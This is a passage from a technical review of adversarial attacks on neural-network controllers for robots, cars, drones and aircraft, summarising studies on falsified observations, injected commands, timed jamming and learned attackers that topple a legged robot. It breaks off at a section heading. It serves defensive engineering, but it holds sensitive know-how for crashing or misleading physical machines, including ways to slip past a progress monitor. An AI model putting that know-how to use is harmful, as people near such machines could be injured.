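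Random errors of the same size pushed the average cost above the limit of 5 in all four car and drone tasks, so these controllers were fragile even without an attacker. This fragility causes part of the damage in the last two columns. Fan and colleagues' robot car, by contrast, stayed on its track under random errors.

The damage also depends on how the controller was trained. With the same car, task and budget, the highest-cost attack caused a cost of 184 against the controllers in the table, but only 27 against controllers trained with FOCOPS and 23 against those trained with CVPO, two other safe learning algorithms. Changing the algorithm reduced the problem but did not remove it, since both costs still exceed 5.

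Liu and colleagues tried to improve the largest-change attack by using it only in the 10% of situations with the highest predicted cost. This raised the cost from 5 to 22 in Car-Circle but lowered it from 48 to 2 in Drone-Run, so predicted cost does not reliably indicate when an attack will do the most harm.

### Attacks built from a written safety rule

Counting violations treats a near miss and a wide berth alike, since both cost nothing. Jiang, Liu and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, instead use signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about measured quantities over time. One of their rules for a robot that must reach a goal and avoid hazards is

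F(d_goal < r_goal) ∧ G(d_hazard > r_hazard)

F means "at some time", G means "at all times" and ∧ means "and". The robot must be within the goal's radius at some time and outside the hazard's radius at all times.

Every such rule has a robustness value, which is positive if a run satisfies the rule and negative if it breaks it. Suppose the goal has a radius of 0.3 m and the hazard a radius of 0.2 m, and take a run with three measurements:

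| Time | Distance to goal | Goal margin | Distance to hazard | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 m | −0.7 | 0.90 m | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.6 m | −0.3 | 0.25 m | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.2 m | 0.1 | 0.50 m | 0.30 |

For "at some time", the value is the largest margin, 0.1. For "at all times", it is the smallest margin, 0.05. For "and", it is the smaller of these two values. The run therefore satisfies the whole rule with a value of 0.05, or 5 centimetres to spare. If the robot had passed the hazard at 0.15 m, the value would have been −0.05.

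Jiang and colleagues train their victims with this value as the reward, which makes reward-lowering attacks a poor way to cause violations. At time 2 the robot has not yet reached its goal, so the goal part is −0.3. The safety part is 0.05, and the reward is the smaller of the two, −0.3. An attacker can lower the reward by keeping the robot away from the goal. Bringing the robot nearer to the hazard does not change the reward unless the safety part falls below −0.3.

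Their own attack reverses the safety half of the rule to "at some time, be inside the hazard". They train a second controller, the attack model, to satisfy this reversed rule. At each time step, the attack model computes the command it would issue in the true situation. The attacker then changes the victim's observation in small gradient steps to bring the victim's command as close as possible to this one. The attacker accepts only false observations in which the robot seems closer to satisfying its goal than it is, so a monitor that computes progress from the same observations raises no alarm.

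The full attack requires the victim's network and a model of the machine's physics. An attacker who knows the physics can skip the attack model and calculate which command would shrink the safety margin most in the next step. An attacker without the victim's network trains a surrogate on the same rule. The table shows the share of 500 runs that had a violation at a budget of 0.15. The last column gives the best result from three older attacks, two that lower the reward and one that maximizes the change in command.

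| Task | Network and physics known | Only network known | Only physics known | Neither known | Best older attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among hazards | 74.6% | 62.4% | 52.0% | 38.6% | 11.4% |
| Drive a car in a circle | 90.4% | 32.6% | 26.8% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| Turn a motor to an angle | 46.0% | 41.2% | 24.4% | 22.4% | 21.2% |
| Control a bicycle's speed and steering | 46.2% | 38.6% | 35.6% | 28.8% | 23.0% |

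Without an attack, violations occurred in fewer than 2 per cent of runs in the first two tasks and fewer than 1 per cent in the others. The new attack's advantage over the older ones is less clear than the first column suggests, because the older attacks also had to work without the victim's network. Against the version with the same knowledge, the new attack has a large advantage only in the first task. The differences for the car and the motor are 2.4 and 1.2 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance in 500 runs. The car result was clearer at smaller budgets. With ε = 0.01, the new attack caused violations in 12.8 per cent of runs and the best older attack in 6.8 per cent.

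Jiang and colleagues also attacked controllers trained with four conventional safe learning algorithms. In these tests they included Liu and colleagues' highest-cost attack, computed with a surrogate. It caused more violations than the reversed-rule attack without access to the network or the physics in 31 of 32 comparisons. For one car controller at ε = 0.15, the violation rate was 54.3 per cent under the highest-cost attack and 22.0 per cent under the reversed-rule attack. Targeting safety instead of reward therefore matters more than writing the rule in temporal logic. The reversed rule is useful mainly when the attacker knows what the machine must avoid but has no numerical cost to learn from.

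Their test on a cart that balances a pole is an exception, because a cart that drifts or drops its pole loses reward and breaks the safety rule at the same time. At ε = 0.03, an attack trained to lower the reward made every run fail, while the reversed-rule attack left 54 per cent of runs intact. At 0.02, neither attack caused any failures. Lowering the reward therefore works well as an attack when reward and safety depend on the same thing, as in many simple balancing tasks, but poorly when a machine can stay safe by doing less.

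The claim that the attack is stealthy needs qualifying, because the monitor in this study computes progress from observations that the attacker has already falsified. Someone watching the car from outside would see that something was wrong, since it reached its target in only 4.8 per cent of runs under the strongest attack. Liu and colleagues' test of stealth is harder to pass because it uses the reward the machine actually earns.

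All versions assume that the attacker knows the safety rule and can alter every sensor. Jiang and colleagues consider it impractical to train a surrogate when the attacker knows neither the victim's network nor its training objective, whereas Fan and colleagues' attack on the robot car builds its surrogate from recorded runs. The strongest version looks only one step ahead, and an attacker who planned a whole sequence of commands could probably exceed 90 per cent.

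### Steering a robot towards a chosen behaviour

Some attackers may want a particular outcome that no safety rule covers. In *RAT*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024) made simulated robot arms do the opposite of what they had learned, such as closing a window instead of opening it. The arms had learned to complete a task and had no safety limit, so the study measures how far an attacker can control a robot rather than how often the robot breaks a rule.

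The attacker first has to describe the desired behaviour. In RAT, a judge compares pairs of short recordings and picks the better one. A network learns a score r for each moment, such that the probability of preferring recording A to recording B is

e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B)), where R is the sum of the scores in a recording

With sums of 2 and 1, for example, the judge should prefer A 73 per cent of the time. These scores are the reward for training an "intention policy", a controller that does what the attacker wants when it controls the arm directly. Another network then learns to falsify the victim's observations so that the victim's commands resemble those of the intention policy. During this training, a weighting function emphasizes the situations that matter most for the attack. Once trained, the attacking network produces each false observation without a new gradient search.

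With a budget of 0.1, the attack succeeded in 77.5 to 99 per cent of runs across eight opposite-behaviour tasks. In eight other tasks, where the attacker wanted the arm to act far from its intended target, the attack succeeded in 72.5 to 97.5 per cent of runs. Random errors succeeded in at most 5.5 per cent of runs in the first group and never in the second. The attack needed the intention policy. Removing it cut the success rate from 84 per cent to zero in one task, where the arm operates a tap.

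Bai and colleagues also compared RAT with an older method that learns false observations by reinforcement learning. RAT did better in 14 of 16 tasks, even when they gave the older method the true reward for the attacker's goal. But the results varied widely. The success rate for closing a window at the wrong place was 72.5 per cent with a standard deviation of 40 points, so the attack sometimes failed almost completely.

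A program with access to the true reward made the 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons per task without error. A person would need many hours to make that many and would sometimes choose wrongly. An attacker who can write the goal as a formula doesn't need human comparisons. Training also passes gradients through the victim, so this version of the attack requires access to the victim's network.

The result shows safety engineers that any list of forbidden events is incomplete. A robot arm that gently closes a window breaks no limit on force, speed or position, but closing it may be dangerous if the window ventilates a room full of fumes.

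### A few false readings at the right moment

The attacks described so far falsify every observation, which gives a monitor many chances to detect them. In *Less is More*, Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024) looked for the few moments when a false reading matters. Their simulated car turns left across traffic at a junction without signals. Its controller receives the car's speed and direction, plus four numbers for each of the six nearest vehicles, and sets only the acceleration. A run lasts at most 30 steps.

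At each step, the attacking network chooses whether to attack and which acceleration to provoke. Its inputs include the number of attacks it has left and what the car would do without interference. If it attacks, a gradient method computes the false observation. The network's reward is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, rather than the negative of the victim's reward.

| Training method of the victim | Collisions without attack | Collisions with the sparse attack | Steps attacked per run | Collisions when every step is attacked |
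|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10% | 96% | 2.5–2.7 | 95–98% |
| SAC | 0% | 88–98% | 2.7–3.4 | 79–94% |
| TD3 | 20% | 90–94% | 2.0–2.1 | 99–100% |
| FNI-RL, designed for safe driving | 2% | 89–94% | 2.8–3.0 | 97–100% |

The ranges cover two gradient methods, with 100 test runs for each. Two or three false observations were therefore almost as harmful as a continuous attack. Krish and colleagues had found that most unsafe paths in their aircraft tasks needed false readings in over three quarters of the steps. The difference is probably due to the task, since an aircraft has time to correct its course once the readings are right again, whereas a car that has pulled out in front of another vehicle may not. The collision rate fell to between 64 and 84 per cent with fewer vehicles, for the same reason.

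A monitor that waits for many suspicious readings before it reacts would miss such an attack. But the car is also easy to crash at this junction. When the researchers provoked random accelerations at nearly every step, it still crashed in 38 to 76 per cent of runs. One of the controllers they attacked crashed in a fifth of its runs even without an attack, and all of them had only 12,000 steps of training, compared with 10 million for some of Jiang and colleagues' controllers.

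Fan, Lei and colleagues give no value for ε, so the false readings may be large. They also describe the attack as black-box, with no access to the controller's gradients, but both of their methods for computing the false observations need gradients, and they mention no surrogate that could supply them. These omissions make the study hard to compare with others.

### What the simulators leave out

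In all four studies, the controller receives a short list of clean numbers, such as speeds and distances, and the attacker edits that list. On a real machine, those numbers come from noisy, delayed sensor readings, often combined by a filter. Jiang and colleagues explicitly treat sensor noise as negligible. A filter may weaken a brief false reading or spread its effect over later steps, and these experiments don't show which would happen.

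Giving every input the same budget simplifies the mathematics but doesn't match any particular attacker. Someone who sends a false satellite signal can shift a car's measured position by many metres but can't alter its wheel-speed reading, while someone who tampers with the wheel-speed sensor can alter that reading but not the satellite position. A small equal budget therefore understates what either attacker can do to one sensor and overstates what they can do to the rest.

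It also allows readings that contradict each other. The car from the start of this section drives at 1.51 metres per second while its speed sensor reports 1.46, so each second it travels 0.05 m further than the reported speed implies. If the car also measures its position, and the attacker can shift that reading by up to 0.05 m either way, moving from one extreme to the other hides a difference of 0.10 m, which builds up in two seconds. After that, the position and speed readings no longer agree, and a simple check could reveal the attack if the sensors are accurate. None of the four studies includes such a check between the sensors and the controller. The check would be less useful against the sparse attack, which may need only a few steps.

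An attacker who controls the software that delivers observations may also be able to change the commands, which would make false observations unnecessary. When Fan, Lei and colleagues replaced the acceleration directly, they caused collisions in 94 to 100 per cent of runs, slightly more than by falsifying the observations. They argue that changing commands usually requires higher privileges and may be easier to detect. That is plausible for a car whose sensors and motors are on separate, protected networks, but much less so for a small robot that runs everything on one computer.

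## Simulation studies: tracking and disturbance rejection in drones and aircraft

False commands are a serious threat to a drone because it stays in the air only while its rotors produce the right thrust, whereas a car can often still stop. Most studies of drones and aircraft therefore measure tracking error or crashes instead of a safety cost.

### False commands injected into a quadrotor's loop

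In the bachelor's thesis *Secure Control Systems for Autonomous Quadrotors Against Cyber-Attacks*, Belkadi (2024) trained three networks with the same reinforcement learning algorithm: a controller, an attacker and a countermeasure that adds corrections to the attacked commands. The controller flies a simulated quadrotor to a given point and holds it there. It reads 18 numbers, including the drone's position, speed and tilt and the target's coordinates, and commands the total thrust and three turning rates. The attacker adds a false signal to each of these four commands on the link between the controller and the motors.

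At every time step the attacker earns the reward

r = (distance from the target)² − uᵀRu

where u is the false command and R weights each part of it by the energy it takes. Belkadi describes the attacker as having limited energy, but R sets a price, not a cap. The attacker can inject anything the drone is physically able to carry out, as long as the extra distance is worth more than the energy.

In each test, the drone started half a metre above the ground and flew towards one of six targets. The attack began after two seconds, and all six flights ended in a crash. The attacker had learned to cause crashes either by cutting power to the motors or by driving all four to full power, and it favoured cutting power because that uses less energy. Random false commands also worsened tracking, but less severely. Belkadi shows the distance from the target only as curves, so the errors are hard to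 compare with those in other studies.

We can learn little from the crashes about the value of a learned attack, because anyone with this access could switch off the thrust without training a network. A drone hovering at 1.7 metres that loses all thrust hits the ground in about 0.6 seconds, whatever its controller does. A more informative test would cap the false command at, say, a tenth of its normal range, so that the attacker had to find the right moment and direction.

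Belkadi also flew two real quadrotors, but attacked them only with the countermeasure switched on, so no real flight shows what the attack does to an unprotected drone. On the larger quadrotor, the networks only planned the path, and a conventional controller followed it. On the smaller one, a Crazyflie, the learned controller flew the drone directly.

### Jamming the link at the right moment

Jamming requires less access than injection, because the attacker only has to block messages. The effect depends on what the motors do when no new command arrives. Often they keep carrying out the last one, which is dangerous. For example, when the line-following robot from the theory section is 0.10 m to the left of its line, its controller commands a speed of 0.2 metres per second to the right. If a jammer then blocks new commands, the robot continues at that speed, reaches the line after half a second,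 and is 0.10 m to the right of it after a full second.

*Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) studies this attack on a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and has to stay near one point. The quadrotor follows no path, so the study measures loss of control rather than trajectory tracking. A run counts as a crash when the tilt, height or sideways position passes a fixed limit.

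The drone was flown with four controllers in turn. One was a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a classical controller whose gains minimise a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared commands for a linear model of the machine. It sent a new command every 0.04 seconds. The other three were learned, and each set both the command and the wait before the next one, up to 0.32 seconds. Training rewarded them to different degrees for sending few messages. An LQR rule overrode the learned controllers if the drone was predicted to leave its safe region.

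Haroon and colleagues compared three attackers:

- The periodic attacker blocks the link for 0.16 seconds at every other decision, without looking at the drone.
- The greedy attacker predicts the next 0.04 seconds. If the frozen command would take the drone further from equilibrium, it blocks the link for 0.32 seconds.
- The learned attacker chooses at each decision whether to block and for how long. Its training rewards it for destabilising the drone and charges it for jamming.

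The table gives the seconds of jamming per crash, averaged over the runs that crashed. The figures after ± show the spread across three separately trained attackers.

| Controller | Average time between commands | Periodic attacker | Greedy attacker | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LQR | 0.04 s | 1.99 | 2.07 | 0.76 ± 0.10 |
| Learned, frequent messages | 0.11 s | 0.60 | 1.56 | 1.07 ± 0.87 |
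| Learned, fewer messages | 0.21 s | 0.64 | 1.85 | 1.24 ± 0.75 |
| Learned, fewest messages | 0.26 s | 0.92 | 1.83 | 0.65 ± 0.20 |

The learned attacker crashed every controller in every run. The greedy one crashed the LQR controller in only 58 per cent of runs, and its average of 2.07 seconds excludes jamming in the runs where it failed. But against two of the learned controllers, the learned attacker needed 77 and 94 per cent more jamming than the periodic one, which doesn't observe the drone. Haroon and colleagues suggest that the timing of the periodic bursts happened to match the intervals at which these controllers send commands. They also attribute the result to their reward function, which credits the attacker for any movement away from equilibrium, however small, and so encourages jamming that has little effect.

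In both cases the spread is more than half the average, so a better training run might have beaten the periodic attacker. The practical lesson for engineers is to test with simple attacks as well. Someone who used only the learned attacker would have concluded that the second controller in the table could tolerate 1.07 seconds, when 0.60 seconds was enough to crash it.

### How little jamming could be enough

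Haroon and colleagues also derive a minimum number of blocked steps. They measure the drone's deviation from equilibrium by V, a weighted combination of squared deviations in position, speed and tilt. With the command frozen, V can grow by at most a factor G² in each step of 0.04 seconds. If V starts at V₀ and a crash becomes possible at V_crit, the attacker has to block at least

N ≥ ln(V_crit/V₀) / (2 ln G)

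steps. For the quadrotor G is 1.26, so V grows by at most a factor of 1.59 per step, and it has to grow about 9.1-fold. Four steps allow a factor of 6.4 and five allow 10.1. The minimum is therefore five steps, or 0.2 seconds.

The proof uses a linear model and assumes that the frozen command is exactly the one that keeps the drone hovering. Any other frozen command would also push the drone, which the formula leaves out, and an attacker who can choose when to freeze the command will want to freeze a bad one. The minimum is therefore only a rough guide for a real drone.

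In the simulations, the attackers needed many more than five steps. A continuous jam from the start of the run had to last more than 80 steps to crash the LQR controller in 95 per cent of runs. The learned attacker reached the same crash rate with 31 jammed steps. It waited one step before its first jam and then split the jamming into 1.8 blocks on average. Letting a command through between blocks probably allowed it to replace a harmless frozen command with a harmful one.

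The attacker can succeed with a poor view of the drone. Haroon and colleagues retrained the attacker on measurements with noise larger than the drone's typical starting deviations, and again on positions without speeds. Against the learned controller that sends the fewest messages, both versions still crashed the drone in every run, with 0.47 to 0.68 seconds of jamming. A camera on the ground might therefore provide enough information. The attacker does need a simulated copy of the drone and its controller to train on, and a jammer that can switch on and off within hundredths of a second.

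Such a jammer has no commands to block if the drone computes them on board. But Belkadi's Crazyflie received its commands by radio from a base computer, an arrangement that suits small drones with little computing power.

### Why false commands have to work against the feedback

When an attacker falsifies a command, the controller still receives the machine's true state and can correct the effect at the next step. In the line-following robot, a false speed a added to the command gives

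xₜ₊₁ = (1 − 0.1g)xₜ + 0.1a

where g is again the slope of the controller. A false speed of 0.2 metres per second then causes these deviations:

| False command | Slope 2 | Slope 10 | Slope 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.10 m | 0.02 m | 0.011 m |
| Sign reversed at every step | 0.011 m | 0.02 m | 0.10 m |

A constant error in the measured position moved this robot by the full error, whatever the controller's slope. A constant false command does less harm as the slope rises, because the controller corrects more strongly. But a very steep controller overshoots, and an attacker can exploit this by repeatedly reversing the attack's sign. A slope of 10 removes a whole deviation in one step and protects best against both patterns.

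*Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether an attacker can overcome this resistance and steer a machine to a place the attacker chooses. The victims were two simulated ground robots that had learned to drive to a goal. The attacker, also trained by reinforcement learning, adds false signals to the driving and turning commands. It needs a working copy of the controller to train against, but not the controller's weights.

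Each run lasted 1,000 steps, and the robot received a new pair of goals, its own and the attacker's, whenever it reached either one. The simpler robot reached 11.1 of the attacker's goals per run and 0.8 of its own. A robot with two separately driven wheels, which is harder to steer, reached 5.5 of the attacker's and 4.7 of its own. In a further test on controllers that Lee and colleagues chose for their vulnerability, the attack cut the number of its own goals the robot reached from 11.5 to 1.0.

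These attackers received only the controller's commands and the distance to their own goal. Attackers that also received the sensor readings did worse, with 6.2 and 1.5 goals per run. Lee and colleagues conclude that the commands already contain enough information and that the readings act as noise. The evidence is weak, because they trained only five attackers of each kind per robot. On the simpler robot, four of the five attackers without sensor readings learned the task well, compared with two of the five with them. The gap in the averages may therefore come mostly from failed training runs.

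They also compared 20 controllers for the two-wheeled robot and found that the ones that often issued the largest or smallest possible command were the hardest for an attacker to steer. Suppose commands range from −1 to 1 and the attacker can subtract 0.5. A command of 0.2 becomes −0.3, which reverses the direction, while a command of 1 becomes 0.5, which leaves the direction unchanged.

The controller that best resists false commands jumps between extremes, which may make it among the worst against false observations. Its output changes so steeply near the switching point that a slightly falsified measurement can reverse the command completely. The jumps also wear out motors and gears, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge.

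### Networks that predict and cancel wind

A false force command moves a drone just as a gust of wind does, so a controller that cancels wind should also cancel some attacks. Neural-Fly, the drone controller by O'Connell and colleagues, computes its command as

u = force needed for the planned motion − K·s − φ(x)·â

Here s combines the position and velocity errors, and K is a gain. The last term is the predicted wind force, where φ(x) contains the network's force patterns for the drone's state x, and â contains the coefficients that mix them.

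The rule that updates the coefficients â during flight responds to the tracking error and to the gap between the predicted and measured wind force. The drone measures the wind force indirectly, by calculating the total force from its acceleration and subtracting the known forces. Because the rule responds to tracking error, the coefficients keep changing as long as the drone is off its path. A third term slowly pulls them back towards zero, which stops them from drifting when the flight data contain too little information about the wind.

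The training data covered winds of up to 6.1 metres per second. In a steady wind of 12.1 metres per second, about twice that, the learned controller had an average error of 8.7 centimetres, compared with 21.6 centimetres for the standard nonlinear controller. A version trained on data from a different drone had an average error of 9.4 centimetres.

*Neural-ESO* (Zhang, Suganda and colleagues, 2026) combines a neural network with an extended state observer, a classical device that runs a simple model of the drone alongside the real one. If the real drone rises faster than the model, the observer treats the difference as the effect of an unknown force and adjusts its estimate of that force until the model matches the drone. The network predicts the force in advance from the drone's height, speed, thrust and tilt, so the observer only has to estimate the network's error. The controller then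 cancels the sum of the two estimates.

They tested this design on a real quadrotor close to the ground, where the air beneath the rotors pushes the drone up and can keep it from landing. The network had learned from landings on flat ground. The table gives height errors in centimetres. For the landings, this is the average error after the drone has settled, and for the figure of eight, it is the root mean square error over the flight.

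| Controller | Landing on flat ground | Landing beside a slope | Fast figure of eight near the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain feedback | 10.95 | – | 4.08 |
| Feedback and network | 2.49 | 3.74 | 5.47 |
| Feedback and observer | 1.84 | 0.66 | 1.91 |
| Feedback, network and observer | 0.37 | 1.53 | 4.09 |

In familiar conditions, the full design was clearly the best. In the fast figure of eight, the network without the observer did worse than no network. The full design and plain feedback effectively tied there, with errors of 4.09 and 4.08 centimetres, although Zhang and colleagues write that the full design outperformed plain feedback. The observer alone had less than half that error. Retraining the network on only thirty seconds of data from the new conditions reduced the error to 0.89 centimetres.

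### What the stability proofs assume

O'Connell and colleagues prove that the position error of Neural-Fly eventually stays below

C₁·|d| + C₂·|ε| + C₃·(λ|a| + |ȧ|)

where d is the part of the wind force that no mix of the learned patterns can reproduce, ε is the error in the measured force, and a holds the ideal coefficients for the present wind, which change at the rate ȧ. The factor λ sets how strongly the rule pulls the coefficients towards zero. The theorem doesn't require d or ε to be small or random. It promises an error in proportion to them, so it also covers a deliberate error in the measured force, though the promise may then be too weak to be useful.

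The proof for Neural-ESO depends on how fast the prediction error changes, not on how large it is. It assumes that the true disturbance, the command and the planned path change at bounded rates, and that the network has a bounded Lipschitz constant. If the feedback and observer gains are high enough for that constant, all errors end up within a fixed bound.

A constant prediction error therefore does no lasting harm, because the observer eventually cancels it. If the error keeps growing at a rate r, the observer lags behind by 3r/ω, where ω is its bandwidth, a measure of how quickly it responds. For example, if ω is 10 per second and the error grows by 1 metre per second squared every second, the observer leaves 0.3 metres per second squared uncorrected. With a position gain of 4 per second squared, the drone then settles 7.5 centimetres from its path.

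Zhang and colleagues also measured how the Lipschitz limit affects the drone's landing error. With a limit of 1, the setting in the table above, the error was 0.37 centimetres on flat ground and 1.53 beside the slope. With a limit of 0.5 the errors were 0.71 and 0.63, and with a limit of 2 they were 1.43 and 2.59. Lowering the limit from 1 to 0.5 made the network smoother, which reduced its accuracy in familiar conditions but also reduced the damage from its mistakes.

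### What an attacker would have to break

Neither study tested an attacker, so the weak points below follow from the assumptions of the proofs and not from experiments.

An attacker could make the network's prediction wrong without touching any electronics, by placing an object beside the landing site like the slope in Zhang and colleagues' test. That slope raised the full design's error by little more than a centimetre, which would matter only in a very tight space. Corrupting the flight data used to train the network could cause larger errors.

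The measured wind force is a more promising target. O'Connell and colleagues' drone weighs 2.6 kilograms. If an attacker adds 0.5 metres per second squared to the acceleration the drone uses to calculate the wind force, the drone calculates a false force of 1.3 newtons and begins to push against it. The resulting tracking error pulls the coefficients back towards their correct values, so a constant false acceleration should lose part of its effect, and an attacker would do better to keep changing it. Rapid changes also work best against Neural-ESO, which cancels slow errors.

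Both proofs assume that the drone's measured position is correct. A false height reading therefore shifts the drone by the full error, with or without a neural network, as happened with the line-following robot. O'Connell and colleagues' laboratory drone computed its commands on board but received its position over Wi-Fi from cameras in the room. An attacker on that Wi-Fi network could have falsified the position without access to the drone.

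The proofs also place no limit on the force that the motors can supply. A compensator can cancel a small false command as it would wind, but it cannot cancel an attack like Belkadi's, which removes all thrust.

### How learned and classical controllers compare

In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025) compared a learned controller with a classical one they derived from the aircraft's equations. Both steered a simulated 4.9-kilogram aircraft along looping paths in strong wind. An adversary changed the six coefficients that determine the aerodynamic forces and turning moments. The researchers used flight data to limit how far and how fast it could change them. For comparison, they also varied the coefficients at random, and they averaged each result over 1,000 runs.

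| Distance from the path | Random changes | Adversarial changes | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller, average | 2.29 m | 2.77 m | 21% |
| Classical controller, average | 4.98 m | 5.96 m | 20% |
| Learned controller, maximum in a run | 6.50 m | 8.02 m | 23% |
| Classical controller, maximum in a run | 9.90 m | 12.12 m | 22% |

The adversary increased the tracking errors of the learned and classical controllers by almost the same percentage. The learned controller stayed closer to the path throughout, and the distance in metres matters more than the percentage increase for an aircraft that must remain within 10 metres of its path. But only the learned controller had trained for 1,000 rounds against this kind of adversary.

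In a separate comparison, Marquis and colleagues trained some networks against an adversary and others with random changes. After 500 rounds of training, the maximum distance from the path under attack averaged 6.46 metres for the adversarially trained networks and 8.81 metres for the others. After only 100 rounds, the adversarially trained networks did worse, averaging 10.85 metres compared with 8.50 metres. A learned controller without enough adversarial training might therefore have lost much of its lead over the classical controller.

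The adversary in this study changes the aircraft's aerodynamic coefficients, which no attacker could do at will in flight. These changes represent errors in the engineers' model, and perhaps ice or damage, so the study measures general robustness. It doesn't show how either controller would cope with false measurements or commands.

The classical controller, LQR, withstood more jamming than the learned controllers. Against the attacker that crashed each controller with the least jamming, LQR withstood 0.76 seconds and the learned controllers 0.60 to 0.65. Under periodic jamming the gap was much wider, at 1.99 seconds against 0.60 to 0.92. However, the learned controllers had also learned to send few messages, so losing one leaves the drone without a new command for longer. Haroon and colleagues did not test a learned controller that sends a command every 0.04 seconds, so their results don't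 show how much of the gap comes from learning and how much from sparse messages.

Results under natural disturbances are also mixed. When O'Connell and colleagues varied the wind speed around 8.5 metres per second instead of holding it constant, the average error of Neural-Fly grew by 30 per cent, from 5.3 to 6.9 centimetres. The error of one classical adaptive controller grew by 26 per cent, from 8.2 to 10.3 centimetres, and that of the standard nonlinear controller nearly doubled, from 14.7 to 28.2 centimetres. The speed of adaptation seems to matter more here than whether the controller contains a neural network.

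### False forecasts

A controller with no learned part can still depend on a learned forecast, for example of the wind. LQR can use one by adding a term that cancels the predicted disturbance. Model predictive control relies on forecasts more heavily, because at every step it plans a sequence of commands over a short horizon, carries out the first one and then plans again. An attacker who falsifies the forecast can make either controller act on a wrong prediction, even if the measurements, gains and program are all correct.

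If the line-following robot receives a false forecast at every step that a wind will push it left at 0.2 metres per second, its controller adds 0.2 metres per second to the right to compensate. No wind blows, so the robot drifts right. With a controller slope of 2, it would settle 0.10 m from its line, as it did under a constant false command of the same size, but a wall 0.08 m from the line stops it after eight steps.

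Including the wall as a constraint in a predictive controller doesn't necessarily prevent the collision, because the controller checks its plan against the same false forecast. After seven steps, the robot is 0.079 m to the right of the line. Under the simple rule's command, the forecast puts the robot at 0.063 m after the next step, safely away from the wall. The robot actually moves to 0.083 m and hits the wall.

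This attack is easier to detect than a false position, because the position sensor still measures the true deviation. At every step the robot ends up 2 centimetres to the right of its forecast position. If the sensor is accurate enough, comparing each prediction with the next measurement would reveal the error well before the robot reached the wall. An observer like the one in Neural-ESO makes this comparison continuously and would cancel a constant forecast error if it responded before the robot used up its margin.

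## Experiments on physical robots

Attacks on real robots are rare, partly because a successful one can wreck the machine. *LiRA* (2024) reports that when a four-legged robot was trained against virtual horizontal forces, those near the maximum easily toppled it and risked damaging it. Belkadi used the networks only to plan the path of the larger quadrotor, which can fly at 131 km/h, because the laboratory lacked safety equipment such as nets. Researchers have nevertheless made a walking robot, a small car and a robot arm fail while they were controlled by neural networks. The walking robot had to follow commanded speeds and the car had to follow a track, so those two trials are the most relevant to trajectory tracking.

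### An attacker trained to make a robot fall

Shi and colleagues attacked a controller that had guided an ANYmal robot in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition that its team won. At every step the controller receives 341 numbers, 208 of which are heights of the ground around the robot, and it rarely fails in the field. The attacker is another neural network. It receives the same numbers and updates its interference every 0.02 seconds, within these limits:

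| What the attacker sets | Limit |
|---|---|
| Commanded speed, forwards and sideways | ±0.5 m/s |
| Commanded turning rate | ±0.5 rad/s |
| Error in the estimated roll, pitch and yaw | ±3° |
| Force on the feet | ±15 N |

Each value can change by at most a tenth of its limit per step, so the attacker needs 0.2 seconds to build up a false tilt of 3°.

The attacker learns by reinforcement learning, in simulation and against the controller itself. For as long as the robot has not fallen, it earns at each step

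−1 + 0.1g + 0.05(ωₓ² + ω_y²) + 5τ

Here g is −1 when the robot stands upright and rises to 1 as it tips over, ωₓ and ω_y are the body's roll and pitch rates, and τ measures how far the joint torques exceed their limits. The constant −1 gives the attacker more reward for an early fall than for a late one. The other terms reward the attacker for getting closer to a fall, even before it has ever caused one. Without the terms for tilt and shaking, training took 650 rounds instead of 240, and without the torque term it took 720.

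An attacker trained on this reward alone tends to swing between its extremes as fast as possible, which real estimation errors seldom do. Shi and colleagues therefore penalise the product of the norms of the attacker network's layers, where a layer's norm is the largest sum of absolute weights leading into any one neuron. This product is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. If the norms are 2, 3 and 1.5, for example, the product is 9, so changing each input by at most 0.01 changes each output by at most 0.09. Keeping the product small makes the false tilt rise and fall smoothly.

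The researchers also tried the obvious alternative, an attacker whose reward is the negative of the walking controller's. It never learned to make the robot fall, because it earns more by keeping the robot upright and walking badly. The controller is penalized at every step of bad walking, and a fall ends those penalties. If the penalty is 1 point per step, the attacker earns 500 points from 500 steps of bad walking but only 50 if the robot falls after 50 steps.

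### What ordinary tests miss

Shi and colleagues compared their method with standard push tests on a simpler simulated controller, which senses only the robot's own body. The robot walked at 0.4 metres per second on flat ground. The attacker could push its body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis, about a fifth of the weight of a 50-kilogram robot, and could push sideways in one direction only. The standard tests used the same range of forces:

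- a constant push of random strength and direction
- random pushes at a rate of one every two seconds
- pushes of maximum force in random directions, at the same rate
- a single random impact lasting 0.2 seconds

None of these tests caused a fall in 1,000 trials, while the learned attacker made the robot fall every time. From the 1,000 trials, an engineer could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that such pushes topple the robot less than 0.3 per cent of the time. That may well be correct, but it doesn't apply to pushes that an attacker chooses according to how the robot is moving at that moment.

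This controller was trained without random pushes, which made it easy to attack. Shi and colleagues therefore trained a similar one with random pushes of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second. It withstood stronger attacks than a controller trained without them, but a learned attacker limited to 100 newtons still made the robot fall.

People also had difficulty finding the weakness. The researchers invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple the simpler simulated robot, using joysticks to control the pushes and the sideways and turning commands. Each had five minutes after learning the controls, and three succeeded. Their successful attacks took an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds respectively. A learned attacker needed 1.38 seconds, even though the researchers withheld the joint measurements from it and limited it to five actions a second to make the comparison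 fairer. The attacker still had an advantage because it had trained in simulation for far longer than five minutes. A person with a week to practise might do much better than the volunteers.

### The attack on the real robot

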